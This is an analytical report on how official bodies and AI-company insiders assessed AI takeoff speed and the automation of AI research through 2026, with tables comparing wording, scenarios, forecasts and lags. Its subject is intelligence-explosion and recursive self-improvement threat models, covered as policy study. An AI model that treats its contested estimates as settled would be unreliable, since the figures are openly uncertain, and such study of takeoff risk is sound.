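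| Nov 2024 | US-China commission's call for an AGI programme | A race to AGI | Not mentioned |
| Jan 2025 | International report, first full edition | "Slow to extremely rapid" | AI use in development growing; effect unknown |
| Feb 2025 | Paris statement | "Rapid development" | Not mentioned |
| Apr 2025 | UK scenarios, full edition | Intelligence explosion | "Possible, but not likely" by 2030 |
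| Jul 2025 | EU code of practice | "Rapid pace" | Possible |
| Sep 2025 | Chinese framework 2.0 | Sudden leaps | Not mentioned as a cause |
| Oct 2025 | MI5 speech | – | Not mentioned |
| Dec 2025 | AISI trends report | Doubling times | Test results, but no forecast |
| Feb 2026 | International report, second full edition | "Accelerate dramatically" | Under way in part; a dramatic acceleration plausible |
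| Feb 2026 | OECD scenarios | "Progress Accelerates" | Under way in part; larger contributions plausible |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | "Inflection point" | Not mentioned |
| Mar 2026 | US threat assessment and testimony | "Rapidly advancing" | Not mentioned |
| Jun 2026 | New UK scenarios | "Take-Off" | Substantial in all five; a runaway loop in one |
| Jun 2026 | Proposed US House amendment | – | A capability for officials to study |
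| Jul 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report | "Potentially accelerating" | Feedback loop under way; self-improving systems "ultimately" |
| Sep 2026 | White House accord | "Super Intelligence" | Not among the reported commitments |
| 2026 | US-China dialogue | "Super Intelligence" in the American name only | Not in either name |
| Nov 2026 | AISI letter | Faster than oversight | Under way in part; full automation "a lot closer" |

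### Belief or vocabulary

Officials clearly changed their beliefs about how much of AI companies' research AI was already doing. That share was far larger by the time of AISI's letter than when the UK government wrote its 2023 discussion paper, and the two texts reflect the increase.

It is harder to tell from the wording whether these bodies changed their expectations. None of them called a self-sustaining acceleration likely in either 2023 or 2026. The UK Government Office for Science moved an intelligence explosion from a wildcard to one of its main scenarios, perhaps because it came to consider it more likely, or perhaps only because the subject had become too prominent to leave out.

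Wording is better evidence of changed belief if it could turn out to be wrong or if it obliges somebody to act. AISI warned that progress could speed up as early as 2027, which gives a year but can't be proved false because of the "could". The EU's drafters asked companies for dated estimates. The UN panel's phrase "exponential acceleration" has no date, so it can't be proved wrong, and it doesn't oblige anyone to act. The American renaming left the definition of what was renamed unchanged.

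Terms can also spread because the same people write several documents. Bengio contributed to the International AI Safety Report, the OECD study and the UN panel's report, and chaired one of the EU code's working groups. All four documents refer to self-improvement, but counting them as four independent judgements would exaggerate how many experts reached that view separately. Bengio did not control every text, and the overlap does not make the references wrong.

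Governments' actions may reveal more than their wording. The UK's new Cabinet committee and G20 plans are strong evidence that its leaders take the danger more seriously than they did in 2023. But a government might act this way either because it considers a fast takeoff more likely or because it considers one too dangerous to ignore, even if unlikely.

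## How official reports present disagreement among experts

Most bodies that have written about takeoff consulted experts who disagreed, and few said which experts they believed. They handled the disagreement in six main ways, some of which are easy to misread.

| Technique | Example | What the reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted range | International AI Safety Report, 2026: progress could slow, continue or accelerate | Which outcome is most likely |
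| "Some experts believe" | Government Office for Science, 2023: many experts think an existential threat "highly unlikely" | How many experts, and whether the authors agree |
| Conditional statement | International AI Safety Report, 2026: progress could accelerate if AI began to speed up AI research | How likely the condition is |
| Stated belief with stated uncertainty | AISI's letter, 2026: "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" | What probability the authors had in mind |
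| Dated likelihood | House of Lords committee, 2024: existential risk "almost certain" not to materialise within three years | Whether the authors used the words in their defined sense |
| Silence | Bletchley Declaration, 2023: nothing on AI that improves AI | Whether anyone considered the subject |

Authors often use several of these in one document. In 2023 the Government Office for Science freely used likelihood terms on questions with little dispute. It thought it "almost certain" that frontier models would improve over the next few years, provided developers still had the data, computing power, funding and skills. On existential threats, where experts were divided, it switched to reporting what "many experts" thought. That switch is easy to miss. City AM's *No10* attributed the view that the threat was highly unlikely to "experts in the Government Office for Science", although the Office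 had only reported that view.

Conditional statements are more useful in pairs because a pair can show what experts disagree about, which a range of dates alone does not. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science wrote that AGI might arrive well after 2030 if it requires a fundamentally new approach, but before 2030 if developers can scale up and refine current techniques fast enough.

The Office declined to estimate the likelihood of its 2026 scenarios. In the same report, however, it wrote that AI systems "will likely" be more autonomous by 2030, and that roughly human-level performance was likely in some strategic fields within a few years. Because the report calls continued progress likely but gives no odds for a takeoff, readers may conclude that a takeoff is unlikely, although the Office did not say so.

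Leaving a subject out altogether is the hardest technique to interpret. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that in the summer of 2025 the automation of AI research was increasingly central to conversations among AI insiders but "largely absent from policy conversations". Officials who did not mention the subject in their documents may therefore never have discussed it, let alone judged it unlikely.

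### Futures missing from the scenario sets

| | UK, 2023 | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | OECD, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios for 2030 | Five | The OECD's four | Four, with two variants of each |
| Slowest | AI still struggles with tasks of several steps | Progress stalls | AI stays close to its 2025 level |
| Fastest | A company claims to have built AGI just before 2030 | Progress accelerates dramatically | AI matches people at most or all cognitive tasks, or surpasses them |
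| Probabilities for the scenarios | None | None | None |
| Missing futures | Largely benign ones, ones with new government policies, and a takeoff before 2030 | The same as the OECD's | AI that is excellent at AI research but weak at most other things |

The UK Government Office for Science left benign futures out of its earlier scenarios because most of the experts it consulted thought that only policy intervention could fully address the risks. It added a more hopeful scenario, "Augmented Growth", to the 2026 set to balance risks and opportunities.

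The Government Office for Science wrote in 2026 that AI capabilities "will continue to increase", and even its slowest scenarios have AI well ahead of that year's systems. Four months earlier, the OECD scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues had treated a plateau at roughly the current level as plausible. Part of the difference is timing, since the OECD team used information only up to October 2025. Still, the two official sets of scenarios disagree about whether a stall is worth planning for, and a reader would notice only by comparing their scales.

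Readers also narrow the range themselves. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the UK's 2026 scenarios for its own planning and kept three of the five, dropping the two in which progress slows. It assumed high AI capability because it thought the important question for health and care was how the UK would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. Choosing demanding scenarios is reasonable for a stress test, but the department in effect gave slow progress a weight of zero. The Government Office for Science, which had declined to give any weights, published the exercise as a case study for others.

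### What an unweighted range withholds

As a hypothetical example, suppose that preparing for a fast takeoff costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20 if one happened. Preparation is then worth its cost if the probability of a fast takeoff is above 5%. At a probability of 20%, it saves 4 on average, but at 1%, it saves only 0.2. Either probability could be called "plausible", so an official who knows only that a fast takeoff is plausible cannot decide whether to spend the money.

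For some measures, an official can decide using only an unweighted range of expert estimates, such as 1% to 20%. If preparation cost 1 and prevented a loss of 2,000, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.05%, so the official could go ahead. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) looked for measures of roughly this kind in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* and made 23 "low-regret" recommendations. If preparation instead cost 5 and prevented a loss of 20, the probability would have to exceed 25%, so the official could reject it. An unweighted range is a problem for measures between these extremes, which probably include many that governments argue about.

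Experts' estimates can be useful even when they disagree. Two groups of forecasters in the International AI Safety Report gave medians of 8% and 20% for one version of a dramatic acceleration. Both are above the 5% threshold in the example, so an official facing that choice would not need to know which group was right.

### Reasons for leaving probabilities out

The main defence for omitting probabilities is that there is no agreed model from which to calculate them. The Government Office for Science distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty. In 2023 it had called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool", because forecasts rest on assumptions about the future, may draw on too narrow a group of experts and often misjudge technological progress. Surveys from 2011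 to 2022 gave dates from 2040 to 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, but they used different questions and definitions, so a single figure based on them would look far more exact than it was.

The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted had low confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress. That is a good reason for caution, but a panel could still publish a wide probability range, such as 5–25%, and label it low-confidence. A statement that "many experts" consider something "highly unlikely" is already a probability estimate without a number.

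Authors may also avoid numbers because many governments have to accept the text. This explains the summit declarations, but it does not apply to the UK's own scenarios or, formally, to the International AI Safety Report, whose writers control its content. The OECD falls in between, since Hobbs and colleagues thanked nine national delegations for their input but published a working paper that commits no member country. Informal pressure could still matter, since authors who depend on governments' support may hesitate to publish a number that some of those governments would dislike.

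The strongest argument for not assigning probabilities is that planners need to know how a plan would fail in each scenario, and probabilities can lead them to stop preparing for the one rated least likely. This argument is much weaker when a government is deciding how much to spend.

### The climate panel and the meaning of words

The IPCC has attached defined likelihoods to its findings since 2001, often on questions where the evidence conflicted. One such question is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. In 2013 the panel judged that the warming was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and gave no best estimate because different lines of evidence gave different values. By 2021 it had narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. Publishing the wide range first avoided false precision and let readers see the disagreement shrink.

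The IPCC has been much more reluctant to give odds for future emissions, which depend on what people choose to do. In 2000 it published a set of emissions scenarios without probabilities, and the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers would have to guess the odds themselves. Many researchers later treated the highest pathway in a newer set as "business as usual", although the panel wrote in 2021 that such high emissions had a low likelihood. The health department did something similar, though milder, when it dropped the slow AI scenarios.

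Takeoff speed depends on facts about the world, such as the returns to AI research (the *r* of the simple feedback model), and on choices, such as investment and regulation. Climate change similarly depends on the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide and on how much people emit. A panel could therefore ask experts for conditional probabilities, such as the chance that progress triples in speed if AI does most AI research and computing power keeps growing at its current rate. The answers would be much less reliable than the IPCC's projections, which draw on long temperature records and well-tested physics, but they would show whether experts disagree about the technology or about what people will do with it.

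Words such as "unlikely" would not be enough on their own to convey a probability, because people interpret them differently. In 1951 US intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Defining the words helps less than one might expect. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked volunteers to put numbers on sentences from IPCC reports, and the answers were too close to 50%, even among those given the IPCC's definitions. Readers did better when the numerical range appeared beside the word in the sentence. An official body that has agreed on the word "unlikely" could easily include the range beside it.

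### The Georgetown workshop on why experts disagree

In July 2025, CSET held a day-and-a-half workshop to examine why experts disagree about AI research automation. Participants came from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They included Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the fast-takeoff forecast *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a "normal technology".

Participants who expected rapid progress often talked past those who expected an early plateau, because they had different views of how automation works. CSET described four such views in its January 2026 report and separately listed indicators of progress. Most of the pairings in the last column are inferences from that list.

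| Picture | Main assumption | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI soon automates whatever holds the research back, and the gains compound | AI moves quickly from engineering to proposing ideas and setting direction, while training methods improve faster and faster |
| Fizzle | AI does more of the research, but the results are too small to sustain further gains | Automation increases while training methods improve no faster |
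| Amdahl's law | Some tasks stay beyond AI and limit the overall pace | AI remains poor at "messy" tasks with unclear goals |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new work that only people can do | Researchers keep having to take on new kinds of task that are hard to automate |

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, if AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. In its explosion scenario, CSET imagined AI raising productivity tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold, which would require AI to do 90%, 99% and then 99.9% of the work. Two experts could therefore agree that AI will soon do 90% of AI research and still differ a hundredfold about how fast research will eventually go, if one thinks people will always have to do the last tenth and the other expects AI to reach 99.9%.

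CSET gave examples of how each side can explain away contrary evidence. At the time of the workshop, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix. If AI automates a growing share of tasks, the person who expects slow progress can reply that the easy tasks came first and that progress will stall on the harder ones. The November 2026 dispute over METR's study of Anthropic followed much the same pattern.

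The most informative evidence may also come late. CSET knew of no benchmarks for the two hardest levels of the work, generating research ideas and leading a research programme. It warned that there might be little sign of progress on either until shortly before full automation.

The participants also disagreed about what would happen after AI automated AI research. Some thought it obvious that AI capable of this would also do well in most other fields. Others thought AI might need large amounts of data from each new field, or slow trial and error in the real world. In that case, large effects outside AI companies would lag behind automation inside them, which would give governments time to respond.

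The participants still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should start preparing for one. They could agree on this without agreeing on a probability, because even a sceptic can think the chance is high enough to justify some preparation.

Official scenarios would be more useful if each one stated the assumption behind it and the observations that would count against it. In its 2026 guidance, the Government Office for Science tells policymakers to ask how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would need to measure, but it doesn't provide the answers. CSET's list of indicators is a good starting point.

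## Whether official assessments lag behind or overstate insiders' views

Insiders at frontier AI companies should notice a takeoff before anyone else. Some critics say official bodies lag behind insiders' views, so governments learn of each advance too late. Others say officials amplify whatever the companies tell them. A third group thinks a gap between official and insider views is healthy, because companies profit from seeming close to a breakthrough and someone should discount their claims.

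Official assessments have lagged behind insiders on data but mostly not on ideas. The UK government wrote about AI speeding up its own development in October 2023, more than two and a half years before Anthropic and OpenAI published much internal data on it. Officials had few measurements, and some of their doubts about those were justified.

### What insiders said in late 2026

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* on 28 September 2026. Its more than 20 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The paper shows what senior people at three companies were willing to sign, but it is not a poll of insiders, because its authors also include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua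 Bengio.

They argue that AI could enlarge the research workforce. Only thousands of people do frontier AI research today, but companies can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, so systems as good as those researchers could add the equivalent of millions more. These systems would then help build better successors, which would expand the effective workforce again. According to the paper, preliminary evidence suggests that this loop could overcome frictions such as diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, compressing years of progress into months or less.

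Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the pioneers considered an explosion far from certain. Limited computing power, work that resists automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could each prevent it. The figure of millions describes how much labour would be available and doesn't measure how fast research would go if chips are scarce.

OpenAI's report of 18 November estimates that in October its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had on the shorter ones, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

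That is fast growth from a low level. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had even odds of completing tasks of at least 16 hours on METR's benchmark, yet months later OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's own two-to-four-hour tasks. The growth is also uncertain, because Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) mentions OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures exaggerate the improvement if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit agents, and understate it if they came to trust agents with harder work.

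Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are only recollections, but they concern coming up with ideas, a part of research for which participants in the Georgetown workshop knew of no benchmark.

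OpenAI's measure of results changed much less than its measures of activity. Agents' working time per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October. But according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index showed frontier models improving by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate, which starts in late 2024, was 14 points a year. That 17% difference is small compared with the elevenfold increase in agent work. The extra work may add little, or its benefit may appear only in later models, since the models OpenAI had measured came from earlier research.

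### Disagreements and interests among insiders

Insiders draw different conclusions from such data. In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But some researchers complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced sloppy work. One thought people were still better at coming up with ideas but had no confidence this would last.

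Official bodies and insiders can also disagree about what would follow a takeoff. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that recursive improvement alone would not immediately change how industry, society or markets work. Somebody who believes this could expect research inside an AI company to accelerate enormously while most people's lives change slowly.

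Commercial interests make insiders' statements harder to assess. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and Conitzer considers it natural to be sceptical of companies that may soon list at extremely high valuations. But he wonders whether any company would advertise how damaging its product could be. The GovAI paper calls for embedded auditors, compulsory reporting and a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki hoped the industry would slow down. These would be odd positions for people who only wanted to sell more AI, but they don't rule out self-interest, because new rules might be harder for smaller rivals to meet.

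Companies sometimes also have a reason to understate their progress. Under its safety policy, Anthropic plans stricter security and monitoring once AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In August 2026 Anthropic said that its leading indicators showed an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR read the unredacted report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. An official who assumed that companies always exaggerate would have concluded that the acceleration was smaller than Anthropic's statement suggested, when METR thought it was larger.

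### The case for caution

Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that the feedback loop had about three-fifths of the strength needed to sustain an acceleration. Another of their reasons for doubt was that better algorithms have historically depended on ever more computing power, which shortages of electricity or capital could limit. AI might also become excellent at narrow optimisation problems without getting much better at the broader work that matters to the economy. The loop's strength can also change, so an acceleration could sustain itself for a while and then fade.

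The economists' estimate is consistent with the GovAI paper, published 13 days later. The economists assessed the loop as it was, with people doing much of the research, whereas the GovAI paper considered what would happen once AI did nearly all of it. Alan Chan, the first author of the GovAI paper, had commented on the economists' draft.

Naam was more sceptical, estimating that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a factor of only about 1.7. The two calculations use different models, but the gap shows how little anyone can conclude from the available data. Naam also admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

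Naam's later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He found that the tasks agents could handle in real work were much shorter than the forecasts implied. At 80% success, OpenAI's time horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicted. His point about task length is convincing, but his point about growth depends on the success rate used, because agents can improve quickly on tasks they usually fail and still fall short of 80%.

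The experiment with two unpublished NeurIPS questions is a better test of whether AI could do research alone. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents proposed some directions that impressed the expert reviewers, but then abandoned those directions based on poor or artificial data. They also gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, so they may have been somewhat harsh in rejecting them. The experiment is strong evidence against imminent full automation, but much weaker evidence against an acceleration with people still in charge, because people at an AI company supply the judgement that the agents lacked.

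Panels of forecasters have also been cautious. Both groups in the pilot study used by the International AI Safety Report thought progress was unlikely to triple in speed soon, but they answered before AI companies released most of their data on research automation.

#### A reassurance that lasted three months

Anthropic's August finding that its pace had not doubled was good evidence against a takeoff when published, but it was out of date by mid-November. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated that the pace had doubled in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

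That percentage matters because more staff or a lucky discovery could also speed up a company. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought a hiring spree, new data or a breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the figure, so readers largely have to trust METR's judgement.

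Five days later, Anthropic told investors it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Cotra had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

None of this shows that the loop sustains itself. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. But the estimate could be too low if automating further parts of research accelerates progress again. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

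### How long official bodies took

| Claim | When insiders or companies made it | When company data appeared | When an official document used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes a large share of a leading company's code | October 2024: more than a quarter of new code at Google | June 2026: Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code a day as in 2024 | July 2026: UN panel, 75% of developers' new code |
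| Agents do a growing share of research | Autumn 2025: OpenAI sets the goal of an automated "research intern" | September 2026: first figures from OpenAI | November 2026: AISI's letter |
| AI has sped up progress at a leading company | August 2026: Anthropic's risk report | November 2026: METR's study | November 2026: AISI's letter, but only as something that could happen from 2027 |
| Automating AI research could greatly speed up progress | An old idea, central to insiders' conversations by summer 2025 | Suggestive data from 2026, but nothing that settles it | October 2023: UK discussion paper |

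Officials have sometimes used companies' figures soon after publication. AISI's letter came 12 weeks after OpenAI's first report and 11 days after the company's November update. In it, AISI used Anthropic's 26% figure about two months after Anthropic released it. Most of the delay came before publication, when only the companies had the data.

The claim about code is an exception, because Google's figure was public in 2024 and the UN panel did not give a comparable one until July 2026. The delay did little harm, since Anthropic itself cautioned in June 2026 that its eightfold increase in lines of code, which measure quantity, not quality, was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

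In its letter, AISI warned that progress could speed up as early as 2027. Three weeks earlier, METR had judged that AI had probably already sped up progress at Anthropic. Official statements can lag behind even when they are meant to raise the alarm. The two statements are compatible if AISI meant the whole field or a larger speed-up, but someone who read only the letter could think that the acceleration had yet to begin.

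### Publication, access and doubt

Part of the lag is the time it takes to produce a report. The OECD's scenarios used information up to October 2025 and came out in February 2026. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that delay alone makes such a study one doubling out of date. Shorter updates reduce this lag, which is why the International AI Safety Report began to publish them.

Production time only partly explains that report's most obvious error, the seven-month doubling time. METR's much faster estimate came too late to be included, but the report's own October update already implied a faster trend. The report cautiously preferred the six-year trend, which would have produced the same number even without a production delay.

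#### Missing access

Lack of access to unreleased models caused a longer delay, as the Anthropic data show. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration became clear when METR added the internal models. Without the newest systems, Anthropic's own published estimate for another model was 1.7 times the old pace, compared with 1.9 in METR's analysis.

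Without the missing data, even experts underestimated the acceleration. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A ministry that relied on public evidence could hardly have done better than specialists who study the question full time.

The problem will probably get worse. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Almost all favoured measures to increase transparency. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,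 explained that the company had redacted so much of METR's study because the details were commercially sensitive and publishing them risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. That is a real danger, but a confidential briefing for a government institute would largely avoid it.

Official assessments lagged partly because policymakers were unfamiliar with tools that anyone could buy. *The unseen acceleration* (Transformer, December 2025) observed that most of the year's advances were in coding agents, which most policymakers and journalists could not use. Someone who asked a chatbot simple questions would have noticed little change.

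Giving officials full access to a company's internal information would not remove the lag altogether. In its 2 November filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own research until after it had happened. By the time a new model scores better on a benchmark, the company has already done the research behind it. Even an official who saw everything Anthropic saw could therefore have recognized the acceleration months late.

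#### Deliberate discounting

Officials were right to be particularly wary of insiders' reports of their own productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called such answers very weak evidence and estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of about two. Staff productivity and company progress are different measures, but anyone who had planned for a twelvefold acceleration in progress would have greatly overestimated it.

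Outside reviewers sometimes discount insiders' reassurances as well as their forecasts of a takeoff. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the company's claim that the risk from automated research was low. METR thought that the staff survey behind the claim provided little evidence, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could do all the research.

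Unless an official document gives reasons, it is hard to tell whether the body that wrote it discounted insiders' views or did not know about them. The UK Government Office for Science gave its reasons in 2023, when it reported AI companies' forecasts of AGI and warned about the companies' commercial interests. Most bodies that played down insiders' views did not mention them at all.

The International AI Safety Report is an unusual case in which an official text can be compared with its main authors' own views. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) said recent improvements suggested that AI capabilities were "more likely to continue improving than to plateau". Four months later, the 2026 report treated both outcomes as plausible and did not say which was likelier. A report that has to reflect more than 100 experts may well end up more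 cautious than its main authors, which is a kind of lag that faster publication or better access would not fix.

### Official statements that were too weak or too strong

Most official estimates of the pace of progress that can be checked have turned out too slow. The seven-month trend, AISI's earlier estimate that cyber task length doubled every eight months, and the OECD's starting point for software tasks all fell behind actual progress within months.

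Officials overstate insiders' views mainly in their choice of words. Burnham told MPs that the world was at a tipping point, which his office defined as the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction. The companies had claimed less. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI found in its September figures that its agents rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI also admitted that it did not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely. METR had concluded that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training Anthropic's models.

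The UN panel went further than the companies by treating the large share of code that AI writes as the start of a feedback loop. A month earlier, Anthropic had warned that such counts reveal little about productivity. The panel also described self-improving systems as AI's ultimate destination, while the GovAI paper, several of whose authors are far closer to the technology, called an intelligence explosion far from certain.
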